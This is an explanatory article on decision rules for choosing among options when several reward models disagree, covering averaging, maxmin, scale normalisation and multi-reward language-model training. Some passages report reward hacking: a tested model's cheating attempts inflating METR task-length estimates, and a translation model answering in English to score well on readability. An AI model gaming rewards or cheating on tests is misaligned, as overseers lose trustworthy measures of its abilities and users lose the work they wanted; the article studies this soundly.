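# Decision rules for acting under several plausible reward models

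## The problem of choosing when the right reward is unknown

Decision rules for acting under several plausible reward models are methods for choosing an option when the chooser has more than one account of what is good or wanted and does not know which is correct. They belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose when it lacks full information. The subject has also become a practical matter in machine learning, where developers infer a measure of human wishes from limited evidence and train systems to score well on it.

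A *reward model* is a function that scores options or outcomes, and it may not match what people want. The *true reward* is the score an option would get from the correct reward model. The agent cannot see the true reward, but it has a *set of reward models* that it treats as plausible, and it may assign a probability to each.

The agent faces a list of options and takes one. An option a can lead to different outcomes o, each with some probability P(o | a), and the expected score of a under reward model i is the probability-weighted average of the scores of its outcomes:

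Sᵢ(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · Rᵢ(o)

Suppose an assistant has four candidate replies to a user's question and three reward models, A, B and C, to score them. Each reply then has three scores, and a decision rule is a method for using those scores to choose one reply.

| Reply | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Even | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Mixed | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Idle is a reply that does nothing for the user, such as a polite refusal. The numbers are invented and assumed to share one scale, so a point from A is worth as much as a point from B. Real reward models seldom share a scale. Push ranks first under A, Mixed under B and Even under C. Idle's last place is the only thing the three rankings have in common.

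### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the reward

Much of the decision theory that bears on this table was developed for factual uncertainty, in which there is one utility function (a way of scoring outcomes) and several candidate probability distributions. For example, two doctors may agree that what matters is how long the patient lives but disagree about the odds that an operation will succeed, which is a disagreement about P in the formula above. When the right reward is unknown, there is one probability distribution and several candidate utility functions. The doctors may agree on the odds but disagree about whether two years in comfort are better than four years in pain, which is a disagreement about R.

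Whether the agent is uncertain about the facts or about the reward, it ends up with a grid of expected scores, one column per hypothesis, so theorists can apply rules written for uncertain facts to uncertain rewards. But when only the facts are uncertain, a single utility function produces every score, so the columns share a unit. With several reward models, nothing guarantees this. The agent also can't find the right reward model just by watching what happens, as it could settle a bet on the weather, because observing an outcome, however closely, doesn't reveal its true reward.

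For a language model, there is almost no uncertainty about what an action leads to. The model writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each step just adds the new token to the earlier text. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, therefore treat the reward rather than the dynamics of the environment as the random quantity.

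### Why data leave several models standing

Often no amount of data would narrow the plausible reward models to one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study the case in which several reward functions fit the evidence equally well even with infinitely many observations. They describe a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into observations. If the true reward is R\*, the learner sees f(R\*) and can at most rule out every reward R′ for which f(R′) ≠ f(R\*). Statisticians call the set of remaining rewards an identified set.

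Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the agent wants the reward for. If every survivor recommends the same behaviour, it does no harm, and Skalse and colleagues find that this is the usual situation when the agent only needs an optimal way of acting in the same environment that produced the data. (Error-free comparisons between courses of action are an exception, because they reveal an order without revealing any distances.)

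Reward models that fit the same data can disagree widely when the environment changes. Suppose a learner watches an expert in a setting where an action leads to state X half the time and to state Y the other half. The expert's behaviour depends only on the action's expected reward, say 5. What the learner sees is then consistent with rewards for X and Y of 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or 1,005 and −995. If the agent moves to a setting where the action always leads to X, the action's expected reward is 5, 10 or 1,005, depending on which candidate is used. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for data of this kind and rewards that depend on the state the agent reaches, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old one's.

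In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) shows that even a small change in the environment can make rewards that fit the old data diverge sharply. On a measure of distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1, some pairs of these rewards can be arbitrarily close to 1 apart in the new environment, even if its dynamics differ in only a single state. Skalse also points out that to infer what people want from their behaviour, the learner must assume some link between the two, typically that people choose optimally apart from some noise, and no simple link of that sort describes real people. The data may then rule out the true reward, leaving the agent with a set of reward models that doesn't include the right one.

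Language-model developers mostly learn rewards from comparisons, in which a person sees two replies and marks the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that people prefer reply y₂ to reply y₁ at σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)), where r is a reply's score and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Because only the difference between scores matters, adding 100 to the score of every reply to a given question doesn't change the fit. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual remedy of fixing the reward of one reference action in advance, which makes the best-fitting reward unique. If the reward model must also estimate the spread of people's opinions about each reply, comparisons still don't determine a unique answer, because multiplying the average scores and the spreads by the same factor leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward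 Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves this by using two fixed reference levels per reply.

These ambiguities have known repairs, but disagreement about unfamiliar replies is harder to remove. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. On new examples similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. On a summarisation task, those of the largest size matched the human preference 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs were each used to select the best of 16 candidate replies, their selections differed more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. A developer looking only at the accuracy figures would have had no reason to trust one model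 over another.

### Over-optimisation

If a wrong reward model merely added some noise to the agent's choices, all this would matter less. The danger is that the agent optimises. A *proxy* is a reward model that the agent uses in place of the true reward, and *over-optimisation* means pushing the proxy's score up past the point where the true reward stops rising or falls. (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a narrower definition, on which the true reward must strictly fall.)

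The table contains a small example of this. Suppose B is the correct model and the agent has only A. As the agent moves from Idle to Even to Mixed to Push, its proxy score under A rises from 0 to 8 to 12 to 30, while the true reward goes from 0 to 7 to 9 to 2. A is a decent guide as far as Mixed, and an observer who stopped checking there would have judged it sound. Experimenters find the same rise and fall in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established the practice of measuring it with a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true reward.

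In June, for example, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR regards none of these figures as robust. It wanted to measure whether the model could solve tasks within the rules, and the test score was a proxy for that.

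An agent cannot observe its own over-optimisation without seeing the true reward, but it can see when its reward models disagree. *Exploiting one model* means choosing an option mainly because one model in the set scores it far higher than the others do. Choosing Push would be an example, since A scores it 30 and the others score it 2 and 1. Such a disagreement is only a warning, because A's score may reflect a real merit in the reply that the other scores do not. Agreement does not guarantee that a reply is good either. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long-winded reply that fails to answer the question but that all their reward models rated highly, so no rule that uses only those scores could have caught it.

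### The averaging rule

The most familiar way to choose is to attach a probability pᵢ to each reward model and take the option with the highest probability-weighted mean score:

V(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ · Sᵢ(a)

With equal probabilities, Push scores (30 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 11. Mixed scores 8, Even 7 and Idle 0, so the agent sends Push. Push wins only because of its score under A, since it ranks third out of four under both B and C. Compared with Mixed, it gains 18 points under A and loses 7 under B and 2 under C, so the gain outweighs the losses in the average. Push would still win if the agent gave A any probability above one in five and split the rest evenly between B and C.

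John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a serious argument for maximising expected utility. They considered an agent that chooses among lotteries, options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. They required its preferences to rank every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles, and not jump suddenly when the probabilities shift slightly. They also required independence: if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it should still prefer a coin toss between X and some third lottery Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. An agent that meets these conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, which is unique except for its zero point and unit.

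This reasoning extends to averaging over reward models if we treat which model is correct as another chance event. Sending Push becomes a lottery worth 30, 2 or 1, each with probability one third. If the scores measure utility on a common scale, the value of that lottery is its mean, and an agent that prefers Mixed violates one of the conditions, usually independence. Independence implies that when two options have the same score as each other under B and under C, the choice between them should depend only on their scores under A, whatever the shared scores are.

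So someone who believes that A has a one-in-three chance of being right about Push, and that 30 points are worth what they appear to be worth, should send Push. The averaging rule accounts for uncertainty through the probabilities, but it ignores how widely the scores are spread around their mean. Hahami and colleagues, who describe the mean as the risk-neutral member of a family of more cautious rules, therefore overstate slightly when they say it assumes that uncertainty does not matter.

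The argument needs probabilities and a common scale, and neither follows from the conditions on preferences. The probabilities are the more immediate worry when the agent is a powerful optimiser. Eisenstein and colleagues call the relation between a language model in training and its reward model "semi-adversarial". Training pushes the language model towards replies that score highly, sometimes because of errors in the reward model, and away from the kind of replies on which the reward model was trained.

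Suppose that A is reliable for 99 replies in 100, and that the hundredth is a worthless reply to which A gives 30 while B and C give 0. Its mean score is 10, which is higher than Mixed's. If Mixed is the best of the sound replies, an agent that keeps the draft with the highest mean will send the worthless reply whenever it turns up. One random draft has a 1 per cent chance of being such a reply. The chance of at least one turning up is 63 per cent in 100 drafts and above 99 per cent in 500, even though A's error rate on ordinary replies has not changed. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) similarly explain that drafting more replies and keeping the top scorer helps at first and then hurts because a larger pool contains more untypical replies, and the reward model tracks the true reward only on typical ones.

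The errors also do not average out over many conversations. A gambler who plays many hands can expect a result close to the average because luck varies from hand to hand. But the agent uses the same three reward models in every conversation, so if A is wrong about replies like Push, the agent gets 1 or 2 points each time it sends one. This does not refute the case for averaging, which never depended on repetition.

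A defender of averaging can answer that the error is in the probabilities rather than the rule. The agent should ask how likely A is to be right about this reply, given that A's score for it stood out from hundreds of others. In the running example, Push loses its lead if that probability is below one in five, which it might well be after a wide search. This seems right in theory, but to work out the corrected probability, the agent would need a fair idea of how each of its reward models fails and how often. Yu and colleagues judge it intractable to catalogue all the ways a reply can earn a high score without deserving it.

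## Putting reward models on one scale

An agent cannot sensibly average its reward models if one scores in points and another in tenths of a point, even if its probabilities are exactly right. The running example avoids this problem by assuming a common scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not provide one, because it does not fix the zero point or the unit of each utility function.

If u is a utility function that represents an agent's preferences among lotteries, then so is

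u′ = k·u + c

for any positive number k and any number c. The expected value of u′ is k times the expected value of u, plus c, so both functions put any list of lotteries in the same order. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. They agree about which of two days was warmer, and about whether one rise in temperature was twice another, but they have different zeros and different degrees. Likewise, a reward model that gives Push, Even, Mixed and Idle scores of 1, 6, 3 and 0 expresses the same preferences as one that gives them 10, 60, 30 and 0.

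Maxmin takes the option whose lowest expected score over the set is highest, so its pick can depend on this choice of numbers. In the original table, the lowest scores are 1 for Push, 6 for Even, 3 for Mixed and 0 for Idle, so maxmin picks Even. Multiplying C's scores by 10 changes the lowest scores to 2, 7, 9 and 0, and maxmin picks Mixed. Subtracting 10 from A's scores instead gives 1, −2, 2 and −10, and maxmin also picks Mixed. Neither change alters any reward model's preferences, so "the lowest score across the models" has no meaning until someone chooses a zero and a unit for each model.

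Of the two changes, only rescaling alters the averaging rule's choice. Multiplying C by 10 moves the choice from Push to Even, but subtracting 10 from A lowers every reply's mean by the same 3.33 points, so Push still has the highest mean.

### What each rule needs

Economists face the same problem when they compare the welfare of different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes several comparisons that may or may not be meaningful. A unit comparison is about whether Ann gains twice as much as Bob from some change. A level comparison is about whether Ann is better off in one situation than Bob is in another, and a zero comparison is about whether Ann is above or below a fixed mark. Adding up welfare requires only common units, since a constant added to Ann's welfare in every situation cancels out when we compare two situations. Picking the situation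 in which the worst-off person does best requires common levels, because we have to identify the worst-off person in each situation.

The same reasoning applies to rules for reward models:

- The averaging rule needs common units.
- Maxmin needs common levels, which for scores with a free unit and a free zero means fixing both.
- Alpha-maxmin, which scores an option by alpha times its lowest expected score plus (1 minus alpha) times its highest, also needs both.
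- A lexicographic semiorder consults the models in order of priority and moves to the next whenever the difference on the current one is within a threshold. It needs only a threshold in each model's own units.

Multiplying both C's scores and C's threshold by 10 leaves all choices under the semiorder unchanged. Adding a constant to C's scores also has no effect, because the rule compares differences between scores. The semiorder doesn't need exchange rates between models, but someone has to rank the models by priority.

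### Zero at the status quo

One way to set each model's zero point is to pick a reference option, usually doing nothing or carrying on as before, and subtract its score under that model from every option's score. The running example already has this form with Idle as the reference, since Idle scores 0 under every model. If A's scores were all 10 points lower, Idle would score −10 under A, and subtracting −10 from every score would restore the original column.

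Each score now measures improvement over the status quo, so a negative score means a change for the worse. Changing the units doesn't change the sign, which makes this zero attractive for low-impact agents that should avoid making things worse according to any model. But choosing a zero doesn't fix the units. If C is multiplied by 10, Idle still scores 0 and maxmin still picks Mixed.

The choice of reference can also change which reply maxmin picks. Suppose the assistant's usual reply is Even, and we set the zero there. Even then scores 0 under all three models, while Push and Mixed each score below 0 under at least one, so maxmin picks Even. If the usual reply is Mixed or Push instead, maxmin picks that one. With a status-quo zero, maxmin leaves the status quo only for an option that every model scores higher, which is reassuring only if the status quo is acceptable.

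### Range from worst to best

Range normalisation fixes the zero and the unit together. For each model, the worst available option gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall in between in proportion. The running example becomes:

| Reply | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Even | 0.27 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Mixed | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Idle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

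Maxmin picks Mixed. The averaging rule picks Even, whose mean of 0.68 beats 0.63 for Mixed and 0.46 for Push.

A single extreme option can distort these numbers. A's score of 30 for Push squeezes its scores for Even and Mixed into the lower part of the range. If we delete Push from the list, A's range shrinks to 12, the lowest scores become 0.67 for Even and 0.50 for Mixed, and maxmin picks Even. So whether Push is on the list determines whether maxmin picks Mixed or Even, although maxmin doesn't pick Push in either case. If we delete Idle as well, Even and Mixed each come last under some model, so both have a lowest score of 0 and they tie under maxmin.

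Suppose a larger error raises A's score for Push from 30 to 100. Under A, the normalised scores for Even and Mixed are then 0.08 and 0.12, both below Push's lowest score of 0.17, which comes from C. Maxmin therefore picks Push, as it does whenever A's score for Push exceeds 72. On the original scale, no increase in that score could have helped Push under maxmin. Range normalisation lets one inflated score decide the outcome, which a cautious rule should prevent.

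The averaging rule has its own version of the problem. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, gives the example of Sophie, who assigns 99 per cent probability to a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent to an absolute ban on lying. The utilitarian theory's scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, while the absolutist theory divides nearly all acts into permitted and forbidden. Range normalisation treats one lie under the absolutist theory as being as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the utilitarian one. Sophie must then tell the truth to a murderer who has come for her family, even if she gives absolutism a probability of only 0.000001 per cent.

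The philosopher Daniel Hausman doubted that equating people's best and worst outcomes would be fair, even where it made comparison possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the worry is that this method would treat a modest person content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, once each has what they want.

### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and applies the averaging rule to moral theories instead of reward models. They prefer to choose units so that each theory's scores have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean) across the options. Their guiding idea is "equal say", meaning that theories with equal probability should have equal influence on the person's decisions.

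They make this precise in two ways, one of which is geometric. With four options, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Theories that give every option the same score lie along a line and can't affect any choice. The further a theory is from that line, the more influence it has. Its straight-line distance from the line is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so theories at equal distances have equal variances. But if we instead measure distance by the largest gap on any single coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation. The three philosophers accept that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure.

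Their other argument borrows from the theory of voting power. They consider how much decisions improve, by a theory's own scoring, when that theory is given slightly more probability. Under certain assumptions of ignorance about the other theories and the available options, equal variance is the only normalisation that makes this improvement the same for every theory. They tentatively conclude that equal variance is the best of the statistical methods.

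In the running example, the standard deviations are about 11.0 for A, 3.6 for B and 2.3 for C. If we subtract each model's mean and divide by its standard deviation, the lowest scores are −0.69 for Push, −0.41 for Even, −0.05 for Mixed and −1.24 for Idle. Here are the choices so far:

| Scale | Averaging rule | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|
| As given | Push | Even |
| C multiplied by 10 | Even | Mixed |
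| 10 subtracted from A | Push | Mixed |
| Range from 0 to 1 | Even | Mixed |
| Mean 0, equal variance | Even | Mixed |

Both arguments for equal variance concern averaging. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat setting each theory's mean to zero as a mere convenience, which is right for averaging, but under maxmin the choice of zero can change which option wins. Suppose A's score for Push climbs again. With each model's zero at its mean, maxmin picks Mixed however high the score goes, but with the same units and the zero at Idle, it switches to Push once the score passes about 70. Using equal variance with maxmin therefore requires a separate argument for where to put the zero.

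One can also object to giving every theory equal say, since more may be at stake under some theories than under others. If a point from A is worth as much as a point from B, as the running example assumes, equalising the variances throws away that information and shrinks a merit that Push may actually have. Normalisation makes most sense when nobody has better evidence about how the units compare.

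### One decision or all decisions

Range and variance depend on which options we count. A *narrow* method rescales the models for each decision, using only the options on offer, as in the calculations above. A *broad* method sets one scale in advance, using all the options the agent might face, weighted by how likely it is to face them.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that narrow methods can make the averaging rule rank options in a cycle. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. From best to worst, the first ranks three options Z, Y, X, the second X, Z, Y and the third Y, X, Z. When only two options are on offer, a narrow method uses only which one each model ranks higher, so averaging becomes a vote weighted by probability. Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4.

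Narrow methods also give every decision the same stakes under every model. Suppose one reward model scores replies for legal risk, and a user asks for a soup recipe. All the replies carry almost the same legal risk, but a narrow method stretches the tiny differences to count as much as the difference between a good recipe and a bad one. A broad method would keep those differences tiny, and a new outlier wouldn't squeeze the other scores because the scale would already be set. But setting a broad scale requires some idea of how each model's scores are distributed over all possible options, which an agent will often lack.

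No method entirely removes the dependence on the list of options. Stuart Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that a normalisation that leads to efficient compromises can't be independent of irrelevant options or immune to lying, unless one utility function dictates the result. A compromise is efficient if it can't be improved under one utility function without a loss under another. An exaggerated score from a reward model can have the same effect as a lie, even though the model has no motive to lie.

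### Units in language-model training

Developers who train a language model on several rewards at once often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reply's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that reply. Many developers add the rewards together before calculating the advantage.

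Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that when rewards are added without first being normalised, the one with the widest spread dominates the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of their sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. If the developer instead normalises each reward before adding, both correlations are 0.71.

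They tested this by training small language models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, eventually stopped writing Japanese when trained on the summed reward. In one example it answered in English and scored 0.99 for readability because the text contained no difficult Japanese words. A separate judge model preferred its translations to those of the untrained model 35.6 per cent of the time. When it was trained with equal-variance rewards, the figure was 68.8 per cent.

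Such scale differences are common when rewards come from different sources. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a score between 0 and 1 for agreement among a model's answers with a measure of the model's certainty that uses a different scale. When the two were not normalised separately, the certainty measure dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten.

Giving rewards equal variance does not guarantee them equal influence on the finished model. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalise each reward separately in *GDPO*, and find that this works better than normalising the sum on tool use, mathematics and coding. But they report that when one objective is much easier than the others, training often concentrates on it regardless of the weights the developer sets.

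These are narrow methods, since they rescale within each group of replies. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a method closer to a broad one. Before reinforcement learning begins, the developers collect a large sample of the model's replies, estimate each reward's mean and standard deviation, and keep those constants throughout. A reward that grows sharply late in training therefore can't change its own scale, but the constants still describe the replies of the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

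### The free constant in comparison-trained models

All these projects add rewards together, so they can ignore the zeros. A developer who takes a minimum cannot, and the standard way of training reward models leaves the zero free to drift from prompt to prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, training maximises

J(r) = E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where x is a prompt, y⁺ is the reply that people preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and E is the average over the training data. A constant added to every score for one prompt cancels out.

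Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum and the median across several reward models meaningless. Subtracting 10 from A in the running example is such a change. It changes maxmin's choice from Even to Mixed, and the choice of a rule that picks the highest median from Mixed to Even. Subtracting each model's overall average score would not fix this, because the constant can differ for every prompt.

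For their study of reward-model ensembles, they therefore add a regulariser, an extra term that penalises unwanted solutions:

J_reg(r) = J(r) − η · E[ ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )² ]

where η is a small positive number. (Their paper prints a plus sign before η. Since training maximises J, the penalty must carry a minus sign to pull the scores towards zero.) Suppose a model gives two replies scores of 7 and 5. Their sum is 12, so the squared sum is 144. Scores of 1 and −1 keep the same difference of 2, and hence the same predicted preference, but bring the penalty down to zero. With one comparison per prompt, the regulariser thus places the zero midway between the two replies. With several, it places it at the average score of the replies compared.

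Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a widely used training library, describes the same term as an option for reward models that is off by default, and gives 0.01 as an example coefficient. Developers who train several reward models with the default setting and take the lowest score have no guarantee that the models share a zero. Reward models trained on labels for single replies, such as "toxic" or "factually correct", do not have this free constant, and Eisenstein and colleagues combine them without adjustment.

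The regulariser sets the zero at the typical training reply, which may be far from the status quo. If one model learned from comparisons between excellent replies and another from comparisons between poor ones, a score of 0 would indicate an excellent reply in the first and a poor one in the second. The models do share a unit, but it measures how much people agree, which is a poor measure of importance. Under Bradley–Terry, a difference of 2 points means that people prefer the higher-scoring reply about 88 per cent of the time, for any model that fits the data well. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, while people may split almost evenly over two pieces of medical advice, one of which could do serious harm.

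## Maxmin expected utility

Maxmin ranks options by their lowest expected score:

V(a) = minᵢ Sᵢ(a)

In the original table, maxmin picks Even, whose lowest score is 6. Compared with sending Push, the agent gives up 4 points of mean score, and 22 points if A is correct. In return, the true reward will be at least 6 if any of the three models is correct, or if the correct model is a weighted average of them, because an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. The calculation uses no probabilities over the models.

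C gives the lowest score to every reply except Idle, where all three models tie, so in this example maxmin chooses the same reply as maximizing C's score alone. With other numbers, different models could give the lowest scores to different replies, but a model that scores everything too low could still determine the choice.

By 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald had developed a theory of decisions based on the worst case. Economists did not work out which preferences imply this kind of rule until the 1980s.

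### One utility function, many probability distributions

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the answer for an agent in doubt about the facts. The agent chooses among *acts*. An act f leads to a lottery f(s) in each possible state of the world s, and the agent doesn't know which state is the actual one. They proved that preferences among acts satisfy a short list of conditions exactly when the agent ranks acts by

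J(f) = min { ∫ u(f(s)) dP(s) : P ∈ C }

Here u is a utility function and C is a set of probability distributions over the states. The integral is the expected utility of f if P is the right distribution, so an act's value is its lowest expected utility across the distributions in C. Only P is in doubt, as with the two doctors who disagree about the odds of an operation.

An urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, as in the examples familiar since Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work. A bet yields 100 points of utility if the next ball drawn is the colour the agent named, and nothing otherwise. If C contains every chance of red from 30 to 70 per cent, a bet on either colour is worth 30.

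The conditions are these:

- *Weak order*: the agent can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
- *Continuity*: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- *Monotonicity*: if f gives a lottery at least as good as g's in every state, the agent likes f at least as much as g.
- *Certainty-independence*: if f is better than g, it remains better after the agent mixes both, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state.
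- *Uncertainty aversion*: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.
- *Non-degeneracy*: the agent is not indifferent among all acts. The formula holds without this condition, but C is then not unique.

Certainty-independence weakens von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which covers mixing with any option. The urn example shows why the full condition must be dropped. The agent prefers a sure 40 points to a bet on red, which is worth 30. If a coin toss decides between the sure 40 and a bet on black, the mixture is worth 35 at worst, when the chance of black is 30 per cent. A toss between bets on red and black is worth 50 whatever the urn contains, since the agent has an even chance of naming the right colour. The preference reverses because a bet on black offsets the uncertainty in a bet on red. A sure reward can't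 offset uncertainty, so mixing both original options with a sure 60 keeps them in the same order, with values of 50 and 45.

Uncertainty aversion requires that when an agent is indifferent between two options, mixing them is never worse than choosing either one. Here the agent values red and black at 30 each, and a coin toss between them at 50.

The utility function is again unique except for its zero and unit, but all the distributions share it, so maxmin expected utility avoids the scale problem of maxmin over reward models.

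### One probability distribution, many utility functions

For reward uncertainty the set has to contain utility functions. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, proved a theorem of this form, in which the agent knows the probabilities in every lottery and is unsure how good the outcomes are. It likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q exactly when

min { E_p[u] : u ∈ U } ≥ min { E_q[u] : u ∈ U }

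where U is a set of utility functions and E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. In Maccheroni's interpretation, a conservative agent makes several expected-utility evaluations and acts on the worst.

Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, restates the conditions. The agent's ranking of lotteries must be complete, transitive and continuous, and a mixture of two equally good lotteries must be at least as good as either. There must also be an outcome that the agent ranks at least as high as any lottery, and mixing two lotteries with that outcome must preserve their order. Every function in U then assigns that outcome the same number.

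An outcome that every model scores the same plays the role of Gilboa and Schmeidler's sure payment. Giving every option the same chance of being replaced by that outcome changes all the expected scores in the same way, so the options keep their order when ranked by minimum score. Idle is such an outcome in the running example, although it is the worst reply. If each reply has a 50% chance of being replaced by Idle, its lowest score halves and Even still ranks first.

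The theorem derives a set of utility functions, including their units, from preferences that someone already has. A developer starts from the reward models and wants to know what to prefer, so the theorem doesn't determine how to scale them. Even if every model is set to give one outcome the same score, each model's scores can still be stretched around that point.

Researchers in operations research use the rule much as a developer would. They observe some of a person's choices, keep every utility function that fits, and look for the decision with the highest worst-case expected utility. Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, trace this work back to Maccheroni. Their version starts from a best-guess utility function and adds all the functions within some distance of it. A larger distance makes the rule more cautious, but *Modified Polyhedral Method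 to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) warns that the worst case may lead to overly conservative decisions when the set is large, and introduces a way to shrink it. The decision in the running example also depends heavily on what the set includes. Without C, the lowest scores are 2, 7, 9 and 0, and maxmin picks Mixed.

Maximising expected profit under a hard limit on risk is also equivalent to a maxmin rule. Andrieu, De Lara and Seck (2009) show this in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions*. They construct a family of utility functions, one for every λ from zero upwards, that score a plan by its expected profit minus λ times the amount by which it exceeds the limit. If a plan breaks the limit, its score falls without bound as λ grows. If it stays within the limit, its lowest score is its expected profit, at λ = 0. Maximising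 the lowest score therefore means maximising expected profit within the limit.

In their example, an investor divides savings between a safe asset and French shares, with a limit on the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. The function that matters at the solution weights a euro below a reference point 6.6 times as heavily as a euro above it. When the limit applies to the worst 1 per cent, the factor is 22. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's median estimate for people was 2.25, so limits that seem ordinary can imply a good deal of caution.

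### Taking the lowest certainty equivalent

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, avoid part of the scale problem by converting every evaluation into money before taking the minimum. The *certainty equivalent* of a lottery p under a utility function v is the sure sum that v rates exactly as highly as p:

c(p, v) = v⁻¹( E_p[v] )

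The cautious expected utility of p is the lowest such sum over a set W of utility functions:

V(p) = inf { c(p, v) : v ∈ W }

Suppose a lottery pays $0 or $10,000 with equal chances, and the utility functions the agent finds plausible give certainty equivalents from $3,500 to $4,500. The agent will pay at most $3,500 for the lottery. Multiplying one of the utility functions by 100, or adding 7 to it, doesn't change this limit, because it changes the utility of the sure sum and the expected utility of the lottery in the same way.

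The central condition in their theorem is *negative certainty independence*. If the agent likes a lottery at least as much as a sure sum, it must still do so after both are mixed with any third lottery. But an agent that prefers the sure sum may switch to the lottery after mixing, because the sum is no longer sure. Kahneman and Tversky had found this pattern in an experiment with 95 people. Eighty per cent preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. More than half made that choice and also preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. No single utility function can explain both choices, because the second pair of gambles only divides each chance of winning in the first pair by four.

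Two utility functions are enough to explain why someone would prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use u₁(x) = −exp(−0.0002x) and u₂(x) = x^0.8, and value each option at the lower of its two certainty equivalents. For the 80 per cent chance of 4,000, this is 2,904, given by u₁, which is less than the sure 3,000. For the second pair, u₂ gives the lower values, which are 535 for the chance of 4,000 and 530 for the chance of 3,000.

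They also give an argument for the rule that doesn't depend on how people behave. Suppose an agent is confident that one lottery is at least as good as another only when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in W. Many pairs then remain unranked. If the agent has to choose anyway, and always takes a sure sum over a lottery when it can't rank the two, then under mild conditions the only way to complete its ranking is to compare lowest certainty equivalents. An earlier result derives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule in a similar way. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) treats both rules as special cases of one general maxmin form, and shows that an agent who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule while unsure of its own wealth will rank money lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalents.

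The method has a serious limitation for reward models. All the functions in W increase with money, so they agree about sure outcomes and differ only about risk, whereas reward models disagree about sure outcomes, such as whether a given reply is good. A developer could still use the idea by finding something that every reward model values and using it in place of money.

Suppose the assistant could offer a refund instead of a reply, and A scores a refund at 2 points per dollar while B and C score it at 1. In refund dollars, the lowest values are 1 for Push, 4 for Even, 3 for Mixed and 0 for Idle. Multiplying C by 10 no longer matters, because C's score for the refund also rises tenfold. But if A scored a refund at 3 points per dollar, Even's lowest value would drop to 2.67 and maxmin would choose Mixed instead. The choice of currency determines the exchange rates between the models' scores,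 and another currency that all the models value might give different rates.

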